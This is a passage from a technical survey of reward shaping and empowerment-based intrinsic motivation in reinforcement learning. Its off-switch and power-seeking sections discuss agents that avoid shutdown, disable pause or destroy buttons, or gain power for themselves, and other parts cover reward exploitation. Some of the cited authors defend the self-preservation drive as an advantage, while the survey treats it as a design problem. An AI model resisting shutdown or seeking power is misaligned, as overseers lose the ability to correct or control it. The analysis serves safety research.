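*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When the agent was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away, it rode in circles. Suppose each circle takes the bicycle from 10 metres away to 9, 8, 9 and back to 10, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal. With γ = 0.99, circling forever earns about 50, while riding straight to the goal earns about 9.6.

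Now let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the circle earns 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. With γ = 0.99, the four rewards don't quite cancel, and the bicycle earns 0.1 per step even by standing still 10 metres away. But from there, standing still forever, circling forever and riding straight to the goal all earn a discounted total of exactly 10, so shaping doesn't favour any of them.

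Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward of a different form changes the best policy in at least one environment. This matters to a designer who wants a bonus that is safe in every environment, but other bonuses can be harmless in a particular one, as in the memory test of Malegaonkar and colleagues. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies of a given task.

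The theorem leaves the choice of Φ to the designer. Ng and colleagues suggested setting Φ to each state's value under the best policy. With the bonus included, the best action then earns 0 on average at every step and worse actions earn less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead behaves perfectly. But anyone who knows this function has already solved the task. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as adding Φ to the agent's initial action-value estimates. A potential over states is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which the agent has to unlearn if it is wrong.

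### Histories and final steps

Most intrinsic rewards don't fit the formula because they depend on more than the current and next states. A count bonus of 1/√n gives 1 for the first move into a room and 0.71 for an identical second move, whereas a fixed potential over states would give both moves the same bonus.

Extending the theorem to such rewards has been error-prone. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recount that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any ordinary reward into a potential-based one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proved that the method guarantees that the best choice stays unchanged only for the first action of a run.

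Even an ordinary potential can change the best policy when episodes end. If the episode stops at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the shaped return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to stop. Suppose there is no discounting, exit A gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, and exit B gives a reward of 0.5 and has a potential of 1. The shaped returns are 1 − Φ(s₀) for A and 1.5 − Φ(s₀) for B, so the agent chooses B even though A gives more reward. In 2017, Marek Grześ proposed fixing this by setting the potential to zero at the last step, wherever the agent is.

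Forbes and colleagues state a more general condition. Let Φₜ be a potential that may depend on anything at all, including the agent's whole training history, and let the episode end at step N. Shaping preserves the best policies if the expected value of

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

does not depend on the action at step t, for every t before N. This expression is the discounted sum of the shaping rewards still to come. The condition therefore means that nothing the agent does now can change what shaping will pay it from now on.

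### Taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues use this condition to convert existing bonuses. In their simplest method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, the agent receives its bonus Fₜ as usual until the last step of the episode. There it receives no bonus and pays a charge of

Σ Fₙ/γᴺ⁻¹⁻ⁿ, with n running from 0 to N − 2.

Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the delay, so the deduction, once discounted, exactly cancels the bonuses. If the lingering agent waits n steps before going to a goal worth 1, its return is 0.99ⁿ, so it does best by not waiting. The method works only if the episode ends, if necessary by a time limit, because otherwise the agent could avoid the deduction by waiting forever.

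The final penalty can be very large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 on the first step of a 640-step episode leads to a penalty of about 31 on the last step. Forbes and colleagues warn that the agent may at first learn that places near the end of an episode are bad, which in most tasks include the goal. So they also test a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that the final penalty averages about zero.

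Generalised reward matching lets the designer take the bonus back sooner. Let m(t,i) be the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The converted reward is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t,i)Fᵢ/γᵗ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to t.

The shares subtracted for each bonus must add up to 1, and the agent must receive a bonus before any of it is subtracted. Each new bonus is then fully cancelled, leaving only the subtractions for bonuses from earlier steps, which the current action can't change. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward that meets their condition can also be written in this form.

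They argue that a bonus that is always cancelled out later can still encourage exploration, because the agent takes time to learn about the cancellation. While the cancellation is far enough away, the agent pursues the bonus and may find the goal as a result. A perfect planner would ignore the bonus from the start.

The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on actions the agent takes later. Forbes and colleagues say this assumption rules out most empowerment bonuses. That is true of estimates that score a state by what the agent does next, but exact empowerment depends only on the current state, so a designer could use it directly as Φ, much as Qureshi and colleagues did with an estimate.

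The main test was DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was proportional to 1/n, where n counts visits to the same place within the episode. These are the results with the largest bonus weight for which γ was 0.995:

| Reward | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | did not converge | 634.8 |
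| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

With the plain bonus, the agent learned to find the goal but also to waste time. Taking each bonus back within ten steps removed most of that wasted time. The method in the third row has the same theoretical guarantee as the others, yet its agent almost never reached the goal. These figures should be read with some caution because Forbes and colleagues report the spread between parallel copies of the environment, not between separate training runs.

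The conversions did less well in a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), by the same group, tested them there with random network distillation. Repayment at the end, reward matching, and Behboudian and colleagues' method of fading the bonus to zero all failed to beat the plain bonus, possibly because the plain bonus helps so much in this game, and draws the agent away from the task so little, that there is little to gain from protecting against it.

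The group's new method did beat the plain bonus in every version they tested. It allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions, and uses learned estimates of state and action values to keep the best policy the same. This is possible because the converse proved by Ng and colleagues applies to bonuses that must preserve the best policy in every environment. If the best action in some state is worth 1 and the next best 0.6, a bonus can favour the worse action by less than 0.4 without changing the agent's choice. But the method depends on those values, and the proof for learned estimates assumes that the learning converges. The estimates are least accurate early in training, when the agent most needs a bonus.

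### Knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling an information bonus at the end of each episode, because an agent that has explored half a maze still knows that half when the next episode begins. They therefore treat everything the agent has observed as part of its state, using a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in, and each step changes both its position and its knowledge. A policy in this larger process is a complete learning algorithm, because it specifies what to do after every possible history.

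In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that gives a reward of 21 per step. It can crawl to a nearby bush for a penalty of 5. The bush has a 0.1 probability of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while trying the bush and returning if it gives nothing is worth 600. But many algorithms plan as if they would never learn anything more. They compare the weed only with moving to the bush permanently, which is worth 280, so the caterpillar stays on the weed. An exploration bonus can correct this mistake.

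Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's position would be worth if the agent had only its initial knowledge. The value of information is how much the agent's observations change that figure. When a caterpillar is on the bush but has not tasted it, its situation is worth 637, all of it opportunity. If it tastes the bush and finds food, the value rises to 3,000, so the information is worth 2,363.

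Most of the intrinsic rewards in earlier sections are signals of one of these values. Count bonuses, prediction error and information gain stand in for the value of information, and a reward for avoiding surprise indicates that the agent may be overestimating an opportunity. Empowerment does both, according to Lidayan and colleagues. The entropy of the actions encourages the agent to try different things, while the uncertainty about the actions given the outcome lowers the reward in places such as the lava. A signal misleads the agent when it does not track the value it stands for, as with prediction error at the noisy television, where nothing the agent sees improves its later decisions.

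If φ is a potential over histories h, the corresponding shaping reward is

γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

The sum telescopes as before. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus preserves the best learning algorithms in every such process if and only if it has this form. The theorem is most directly useful in meta-learning, where an outer algorithm trains an agent on many tasks to make it good at learning new ones.

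Lidayan and colleagues tested it with pairs of slot-machine arms that paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and gave the agent ten pulls per pair. Early in training, the outer algorithm produced agents that explored too much, so they set φ to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first, and to zero after the last pull. Over ten training runs, this sped up meta-learning, and the agents still learned the best strategy. When the pull count itself was the bonus, the agents kept pulling that arm however badly it did afterwards, even though an arm that wins on the first pull has a one in ten chance of being the bad one.

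### Potentials that can only rise

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that does well in each episode, and there the end of the episode matters again. If φ carries over between episodes, a policy that starts at training step t and runs for N steps has a shaped return of

G − φ(hₜ) + γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ).

The last term depends on what the agent learns during the episode, so it can pull the agent away from the task. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this pull eventually becomes negligible if φ is bounded and never falls during training. Such a φ eventually has less than any given ε left to gain, and from then on a policy that maximises the shaped return is less than ε worse at the task than the best policy. The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes, and it assumes that training finds such a policy.

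The condition is stricter than it looks, because useful information can lower the value of a situation. If the caterpillar finds the bush empty, the value of its situation falls from 637 to 394, so by the definition above the information is worth −243, even though tasting is worthwhile on average. An agent's certainty can also fall after a surprising observation, although Lidayan and colleagues list information gain among the bonuses that naturally meet the condition. A designer can avoid this problem by using the highest value so far.

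In one demonstration, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and φ was the number of different levers it had tried. The agent tried more levers than an agent without a bonus and still settled on the rewarded lever. A bonus for the entropy of its last ten pulls made it keep switching between the rewarded lever and others.

Here γ was 0.9, so an agent that has tried all 100 levers gets 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 from shaping on every pull. This penalty is harmless when pulling goes on forever, because it is the same for every lever. In a task that the agent can end early, it would give the agent a reason to stop quickly, whether or not the task was done. The proof therefore requires episodes of equal length. If an episode ends early, the designer has to add to the last step's reward all the shaping rewards that would have followed.

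Mountain Car shows the difference between potentials over states and potentials over histories. The car starts in a valley and must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a flag on one of the hills. It loses 1 per step for up to 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs of each:

- Paying for distance directly got the car further up the slopes early on, but it then learned to avoid the flag. They multiplied the distance by 4, so every step spent more than 0.25 units from the bottom earned more than it cost.
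- Using the current distance as Φ left the best policy unchanged but didn't help the car learn. What the car earned on the way up it lost when it rolled back, as it must do to build up speed.
- Using the greatest distance so far, slightly smoothed, as φ helped the car reach the flag sooner, and it went on doing so.

All three rewards draw on knowledge of this particular task, so the experiment supports the construction more than it supports intrinsic motivation.

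Lidayan and colleagues also convert curiosity bonuses, replacing the prediction error with two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model at the current state, which attracts the agent to unfamiliar places. The other is the best accuracy the agent's forward model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, which watching television cannot keep raising forever. In a corridor of eight places with a television near the start and a reward at the far end, a strong enough curiosity bonus made the agent watch television. With the converted bonus, the agent found the reward faster than an agent with no bonus.

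However, they wrote the fixed model by hand, and its error was 0 at the start, 1 in the next three places and 3 in the last four. In a corridor, the agent can use this error to find roughly where the reward is. The error of a model trained on the agent's own experience might be less helpful.

### Five maps

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged may still affect how trained agents behave. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) compared agents trained without a bonus with agents trained with one of three bonuses, either plain or converted by reward matching. They used five MiniGrid maps, with ten training runs for each combination of map and reward. The count bonus was 1/√n, the entropy bonus rewarded the agent for choosing its actions unpredictably, and the curiosity bonus was the prediction error on action-guessing features.

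The effects on the task differed from map to map:

- In the small DoorKey, agents with a bonus reached the maximum reward earlier, and matching delayed them. The agent without a bonus failed in two of its ten runs.
- In an empty room, most bonuses helped slightly. Matched agents explored less than agents with no bonus, but there was little to explore.
- In FourRooms, where the agent has to search for the goal, every bonus except matched entropy lowered the average reward.
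- In RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open two doors in the right order, the plain count bonus and both versions of curiosity succeeded in all ten runs. Agents without a bonus succeeded in eight, and those with matched count or matched entropy bonuses in seven. With plain entropy, agents settled on a poor policy.
- In a larger DoorKey, only the count bonus worked at all. It succeeded in four runs when plain and six when matched.

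To measure changes in behaviour, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues let each trained agent act for 5,000 steps on ten versions of a map and recorded the share of time it spent in each cell. The policy divergence between an agent and the one trained without a bonus is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between their shares. It ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 2, when the two agents visit no cell in common. They left out the larger DoorKey because most agents never learned it.

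| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Count, matched | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy, matched | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Curiosity, matched | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Matching increased the divergence in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and the averages were almost equal, at 0.59 for the plain bonuses and 0.60 for the matched ones. If low divergence indicated a harmless bonus, these results would mean that matching had no benefit.

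But the theorem preserves a set of best policies, and a task can have many such policies. In the empty room, one agent might go right along the top wall and then down, while another goes down first and then right. Their paths are 27 cells each and share only the first and last cells, so their divergence is about 1.85. Their returns differ only because the second agent has to make one extra turn, since it starts facing right. A bonus could send one training run along the top and another down the side without harming either.

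The comparison agent had not found an efficient route in RedBlueDoors, so an agent that had found one would count as divergent. In the empty room, the agents with the matched entropy bonus followed the best route, but their divergence was 0.78. The table also doesn't show how much two agents trained without a bonus differ from each other, so it is hard to tell how much of any divergence is due to chance. Low divergence doesn't prove success either, because an agent can spend the right amount of time in each cell but do things there in the wrong order.

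A more informative test would compare each agent's return with the best possible return, or check how often its actions are among the best available. Longer training would also help. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues list settings that imply about 2 million frames per run, but they also give totals of 10 million and 20.48 million. They acknowledge that methods guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged still departed from the baseline in short runs, and that there may not be enough time or computing power to reach the optimum.

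### A task reward that is itself wrong

All these methods preserve the best policies for the task reward, including policies that exploit a mistake in it. If Klissarov and colleagues had converted Motif's bonus into a potential-based form, a perfect NetHack agent would have headed for whichever oracle, real or hallucinated, it could reach sooner or more reliably. Either choice would have been consistent with the guarantee.

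Because its terms telescope, potential-based shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. If the task reward ranks a cheating policy above an honest one, the shaped reward does too. Shaping can still affect which policy the agent finds first in training. A potential that leads towards the real oracle might keep the agent from discovering the false one, but if the agent did discover it, the shaped reward would still favour cheating.

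## Empowerment as a final goal, for the agent or for the people it serves

A potential-based bonus cancels out, so it doesn't change the agent's best policy. If a designer instead rewards an agent for its empowerment at every step, the rewards add up. Control then becomes a final goal, meaning that the agent earns reward for having control whether or not it uses that control for anything else. Other designers reward an assistant for the empowerment of the people around it.

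### Guarding the off switch

Once someone switches a robot off, it ends up in the same state whatever it tries to do, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. A risk of being switched off also lowers its empowerment. Suppose a robot on open floor can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives 5.93 bits. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off during those steps and put it in a cupboard, its empowerment falls to 0.9 × 5.93 = 5.34 bits. If the robot breaks the switch or keeps away from the person, it gains 0.59 bits.

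Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, simulated a robot whose safety system shuts it down when it comes within a set distance of a person. Its empowerment fell to zero within that distance, so a robot maximising its own empowerment would stay farther away. They also describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game, where the player could kill the companion with an arrow. The companion assumed that all of the player's actions were equally likely, so it avoided the line of fire. Its designers reduced this tendency by making it assume that the player would never kill it. This changes the companion's prediction but not its reward, so a robot with the same assumption would leave its off switch alone only as long as it didn't expect anyone to use it.

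Salge and Polani see self-preservation as an advantage. They wanted to capture the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the third of which requires a robot to protect its own existence. They treat such drives as secondary to the robot's main job.

### Power as a means

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policies for most reward functions keep options open, even though those functions don't explicitly reward having options. For example, suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which is one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we draw the rewards of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, there is a 75% chance that the best one requires staying on.

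An agent rewarded only for empowerment always stays on, because staying on offers log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and being off offers none. It then prefers to wait at the junction, whereas the agent with a task picks one of the three outcomes and gives up the others. The agent with a task must also plan far enough ahead to see the value of its options. Empowerment includes this lookahead in the reward, so even an agent that maximizes only its next reward can learn to avoid the switch.

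A designer can in principle remove the instrumental motive by choosing a task reward that is highest when the agent accepts being switched off. If there is also an empowerment bonus, the reward for accepting must exceed the total discounted bonus the agent would earn by staying on. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.01, staying on forever in the open room is worth 0.01 × 5.93 × 100 = 5.93, so a reward of 1 for accepting is too small.

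### Does an ideal agent maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideal reward-maximising agent seeks power for its own sake as well. They start from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions instead of searching through every plan. Its prediction ζ is a weighted mixture of possible policies. They add a term, with weight λ, that is meant to draw ζ towards the best policy π*, and then derive

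variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ KL(π*ᵢ‖ζᵢ),

where the sum runs over the next k steps. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π*, the divergence goes to zero and the variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that universal AI maximises empowerment.

This doesn't follow, because the equation has the form of the Barber–Agakov bound, in which the divergence is the gap between the estimate and the true value. Closing the gap makes the estimate accurate, but it doesn't make the agent's empowerment high. Suppose an agent's best policy for its task reward is to switch itself off. A good learner will predict this perfectly, so the divergence will be zero, but the agent's empowerment will be zero too.

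The derivation has other problems. In the bound, a decoder infers actions from the outcome they caused, but Hayashi and Takahashi replace the decoder with the agent's policy, which chooses actions before their outcome exists. They also define the outcome as the agent's later history, which contains the actions. The actions could be read directly from that history, so the mutual information would equal the entropy of the actions, however little they achieved.

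The convergence step also doesn't follow from the theorem they cite, which shows that Self-AIXI's expected return approaches the best achievable one. Two policies can earn the same return with different actions, like the two routes through the empty room in the previous section, so ζ need not approach π*. The added term also requires the agent to know π* already. With a positive λ, as in their main formula, the term lowers the score of actions that π* favours more than ζ does, which is the opposite of what they intend.

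They state that they assume unlimited computing power, an agent that considers the true environment possible, and a tractable approximation of empowerment. The argument would fail even if all three assumptions held. They are right that an agent with an explicit empowerment bonus will prefer a region with many options to one with few when both give the same reward, but the bonus itself produces that preference. They also treat empowerment and curiosity as one drive, although the empowered agent gives up information for control in the alarm environment.

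### Paying an assistant for someone else's control

Salge and Polani define human empowerment as the channel capacity from a person's actions to what she later perceives, and have the robot choose actions that raise it. In one simulation, a laser that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's path. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that she can pass, and low when it stands close enough to get in her way. To keep the robot within her influence, they add a third quantity, the capacity from her actions to the robot's sensors. The designer has to weigh the three against each other. In the dungeon game, a companion that maximized a weighted sum of the three saved itself first, because the player had more health left, and then killed two enemies that threatened them.

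Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested human empowerment against the usual alternative, which is to infer a person's goal from her actions. Their assistant earns

R = R_original + c × (human empowerment),

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions and c is a weight. In a grid world, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and only the assistant could move them. It estimated her empowerment from 1,000 sampled trajectories by taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. The table gives the success rates over 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful ones:

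| Assistant | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Raises her empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
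| Raises the variance of final states | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the person's true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the two were stuck. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem but was slower. Its advantage depends on the situation, since Du and colleagues chose cases where the person starts out trapped and almost any extra freedom helps.

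In continuous settings, the variance in the fifth row can stand in for empowerment and takes less computation to estimate. In one study, people steered a simulated lunar lander with help from an assistant trained using this variance. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and people landed successfully significantly more often, though it did not outperform an assistant that knew where they wanted to land. However, variance measures control only if noise is about the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of the person's actions. A lander tumbling in a storm could end up in many different places whatever its pilot did, so an assistant could be rewarded for seeking out the storm without giving the pilot more control.

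Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, reward the assistant for the effect of the person's own actions:

r = (φ(s,a_R,a_H) − φ′(s,a_R))ᵀψ(g),

where a_R is the assistant's action, a_H the person's, and g a later state. Networks learn φ, φ′ and ψ by contrasting states that really followed a situation with states that didn't. The reward is then roughly how much knowing the person's action raises the log-probability of g. If g has a 20% chance on average but an 80% chance after what she did, the assistant earns ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. On average this gives her effective empowerment, the information her current behaviour conveys. The assistant alternates between updating the networks and improving its policy on the resulting reward, so nobody has to specify her goals.

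### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Most of these tests used grid worlds or simple games. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that complete a programmer's code. The next token (a word or part of a word) has an effective empowerment of

I(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token),

given the text so far. If a token is easy to predict, its entropy is low and so is the control the programmer exercises by typing it. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop where she has a real decision to make.

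The Empower method takes existing programs and cuts each at a random point. It finds the longest continuation whose probability, according to a language model, exceeds 2^(−η), and trains the assistant to produce it. With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6, the joint probability is 0.91 for the first three and 0.55 for all four, so the training example ends after the third.

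Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on another language model's solutions to 4,138 programming problems. They tested the assistants on 554 new problems, with a language model playing the programmer. Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by 192% on average over an assistant fine-tuned without the stopping rule. They then gave 18 people two assistants in random order, without telling them which was which. One was Empower, this time with η set to 4, and the other was the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion.

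| Study with 18 programmers | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but a smaller preference (61%) for the relevance of Empower's suggestions was not. The study shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less. It can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of fine-tuning in general, because the other assistant wasn't fine-tuned.

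Entropy is also only loosely linked to empowerment. Low entropy guarantees low empowerment, but empowerment can also be low when entropy is high. And since the assistant imitates existing text, it never searches for new ways to increase a programmer's empowerment. That makes the method hard to game, but it also means that the results provide little evidence about an assistant that does maximise empowerment. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that someone could create a general power-seeking agent by training an assistant to empower itself, but say that their own methods don't pose this risk because they focus on collaboration between people and AI.

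### Counting goals instead of bits

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace channel capacity with a count of the goals a person could achieve. A goal is a set of states she might want to reach, and V(g) is the probability that she would reach goal g if she had it, given her mistakes and other people's behaviour. With the settings in their experiment, her power is

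W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Squaring favours reliability. Two outcomes that she can bring about for certain give 1 bit, while four that she can reach only half the time give log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

For several people, the robot's reward at each step is

U = −(Σ 2^(−W))^1.1,

where the sum now runs over people. This protects everyone's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes one person's bit away, her term alone rises to 1, so no amount of extra power for the other person can make up for it. The robot maximises the discounted total only softly, choosing better actions more often but not always, because the measure may omit something important about power.

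In the experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The robot didn't know the goal, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The experiment is a proof of concept in a tiny world with one person, so it doesn't test the part of the reward that protects people from each other.

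In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) revise the formulas and derive them from explicit axioms. They also work out what the robot would do in simple situations. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and loses little by waiting, the robot asks her to confirm once, which raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. The robot would also make binding promises about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

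A robot that aims to empower people may still resist being switched off. In most cases it would leave its pause button working but disable the button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently remove the help that gives people power. If people depended on it heavily enough, it might disable the pause button too. It would preserve itself as a means of empowering people rather than as an end, as in the argument of Turner and colleagues. If someone wanted to destroy the robot because its model of the world was wrong, the robot would still rely on that model when deciding whether to let them.

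### More options without more help

An agent can also game a reward for human empowerment by exploiting its limited horizon. If an assistant looks only five steps ahead, it can lock a door six steps from a person without lowering her current empowerment. Adding up her empowerment over time helps only if the assistant expects her to go near the door. A short horizon also gives the assistant an incentive to give people options now even if they lose more options later as a result. Heitzig and Potham penalise uneven power over time for this reason, but the discount factor still determines how much the distant future counts.

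The description of the state matters as much. Doubling the number of places a person can reach adds 1 bit of empowerment, while a dial with 1,000 distinguishable settings adds almost 10. If the state records the dial's setting, the assistant gets more reward for installing the dial than for unlocking the other half of the building. This is a wrong optimum rather than an estimation error. Counting goals has the same weakness if each setting counts as a goal. Heitzig and Potham list the model's level of detail and the choice of goals among the things that could go wrong.

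They argue that their robot would at least not overwhelm people with options. If each of k options serves a different goal and the person chooses imperfectly, the best menu has about

k = e^β − 1

options when the exponent on V is 2, where β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. With β = 3, the robot offers 19. She would then get the one she wanted only 53% of the time, compared with 95% if there were two options. The menu of 19 still scores 2.40 bits and the menu of two only 0.86. If she would only ever want two of the items, the other 17 just make her more likely to get the wrong one.

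Effective empowerment can reward an assistant for a person's indecision. Suppose two doors lead to different rooms, and a sign shows which room has dinner. A hungry person always chooses that room, so her choice conveys no information and her effective empowerment is zero. If the assistant removes the sign and she picks at random, her effective empowerment rises to 1 bit. Channel capacity is 1 bit either way, so it avoids this problem, but it gives the assistant no reason to put up the sign.

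### One person's control at another's cost

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to the usual pair of user and assistant. In 5×5 grids, both people pursued goals of their own while the assistant learned to help the user, either by raising her effective empowerment three steps ahead or by inferring her goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if his effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. These are the shares of 100 random layouts in which this happened:

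| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an empowerment-maximising assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing him would not have helped the user. Whether the assistant made him worse off in the second layout depends on the comparison. He is worse off than with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which might free him by accident, but no worse off than with no assistant.

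Goal inference did at least as badly as empowerment in every row, and far worse when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that infers goals treats the bystander as interference, whereas the empowerment calculation already assumes that he moves at random. So the results are more a warning about serving one person in a shared space than an argument for goal inference.

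One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer of her goals. Someone also has to choose how much weight each person's empowerment gets, and with many bystanders the assistant needs to know what each of them can do. Heitzig and Potham's formula sets these weights by favouring whoever has the least power, but that is a moral judgement by the designer that other people might reject.

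### A substitute for learning what people want

The case for empowerment is strongest when an assistant has little idea what someone wants and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Empowerment doesn't require a list of candidate goals, and it leaves people room to change their minds. Heitzig and Potham add that human preferences change and that different preferences can produce the same behaviour. But Du and colleagues found that when the assistant had a short, correct list of goals, inferring the goal worked as reliably as empowerment and took fewer steps.

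The objection to empowerment as a final goal is that it measures how many options a person has, but not how good they are. A person choosing among four doors has 2 bits of empowerment whether the doors lead to four different gardens or four different rooms that smell of sewage. Looking further ahead would help if the doors led to prison cells, because a prisoner can achieve few later goals, but it wouldn't help with the smell, which takes away no options. To prefer the gardens, the assistant has to learn something about what people like.

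Heitzig and Potham also concede that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, or might gain more power for itself than for the people it serves. They reply that the robot would do such things only when this raised total human power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. This reply assumes that their measure of power is right, which is the point in dispute. They suggest penalising the robot for false beliefs and call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail.

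Both Du and colleagues and Heitzig and Potham propose combining empowerment with goal inference. In Heitzig and Potham's version, the robot begins with no idea what a person wants and gradually gives more weight to the goals she seems to have. It is hard to decide how far to trust those weights. Suppose the robot can either open one door fully and lock the other, or leave both stiff, so that she gets through whichever she chooses 90% of the time. Because the formula squares her chance of success, leaving both stiff scores 0.81, while opening one scores the probability that she wants that door. Once the robot is more than 81% sure which door she wants, it locks the other. If it has guessed wrong, she can no longer reach her goal, like the person in the grid world whose goal has a block on top of it.

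## Intrinsic rewards in training language models

Assistants trained to empower people learn from what those people do or write, but a language model can also compute a reward from its own output alone. Researchers have recently used such rewards to train models on mathematics and programming problems without providing the answers. The reward is higher when the model is confident or when several of its attempts agree.

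### Training on checkable answers

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, samples one token and appends it to the text. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the probabilities are the policy.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a full response to a problem and a program checks it. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer or, for code, if the program passes its tests. Otherwise it is 0. A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, samples several responses to the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

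Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

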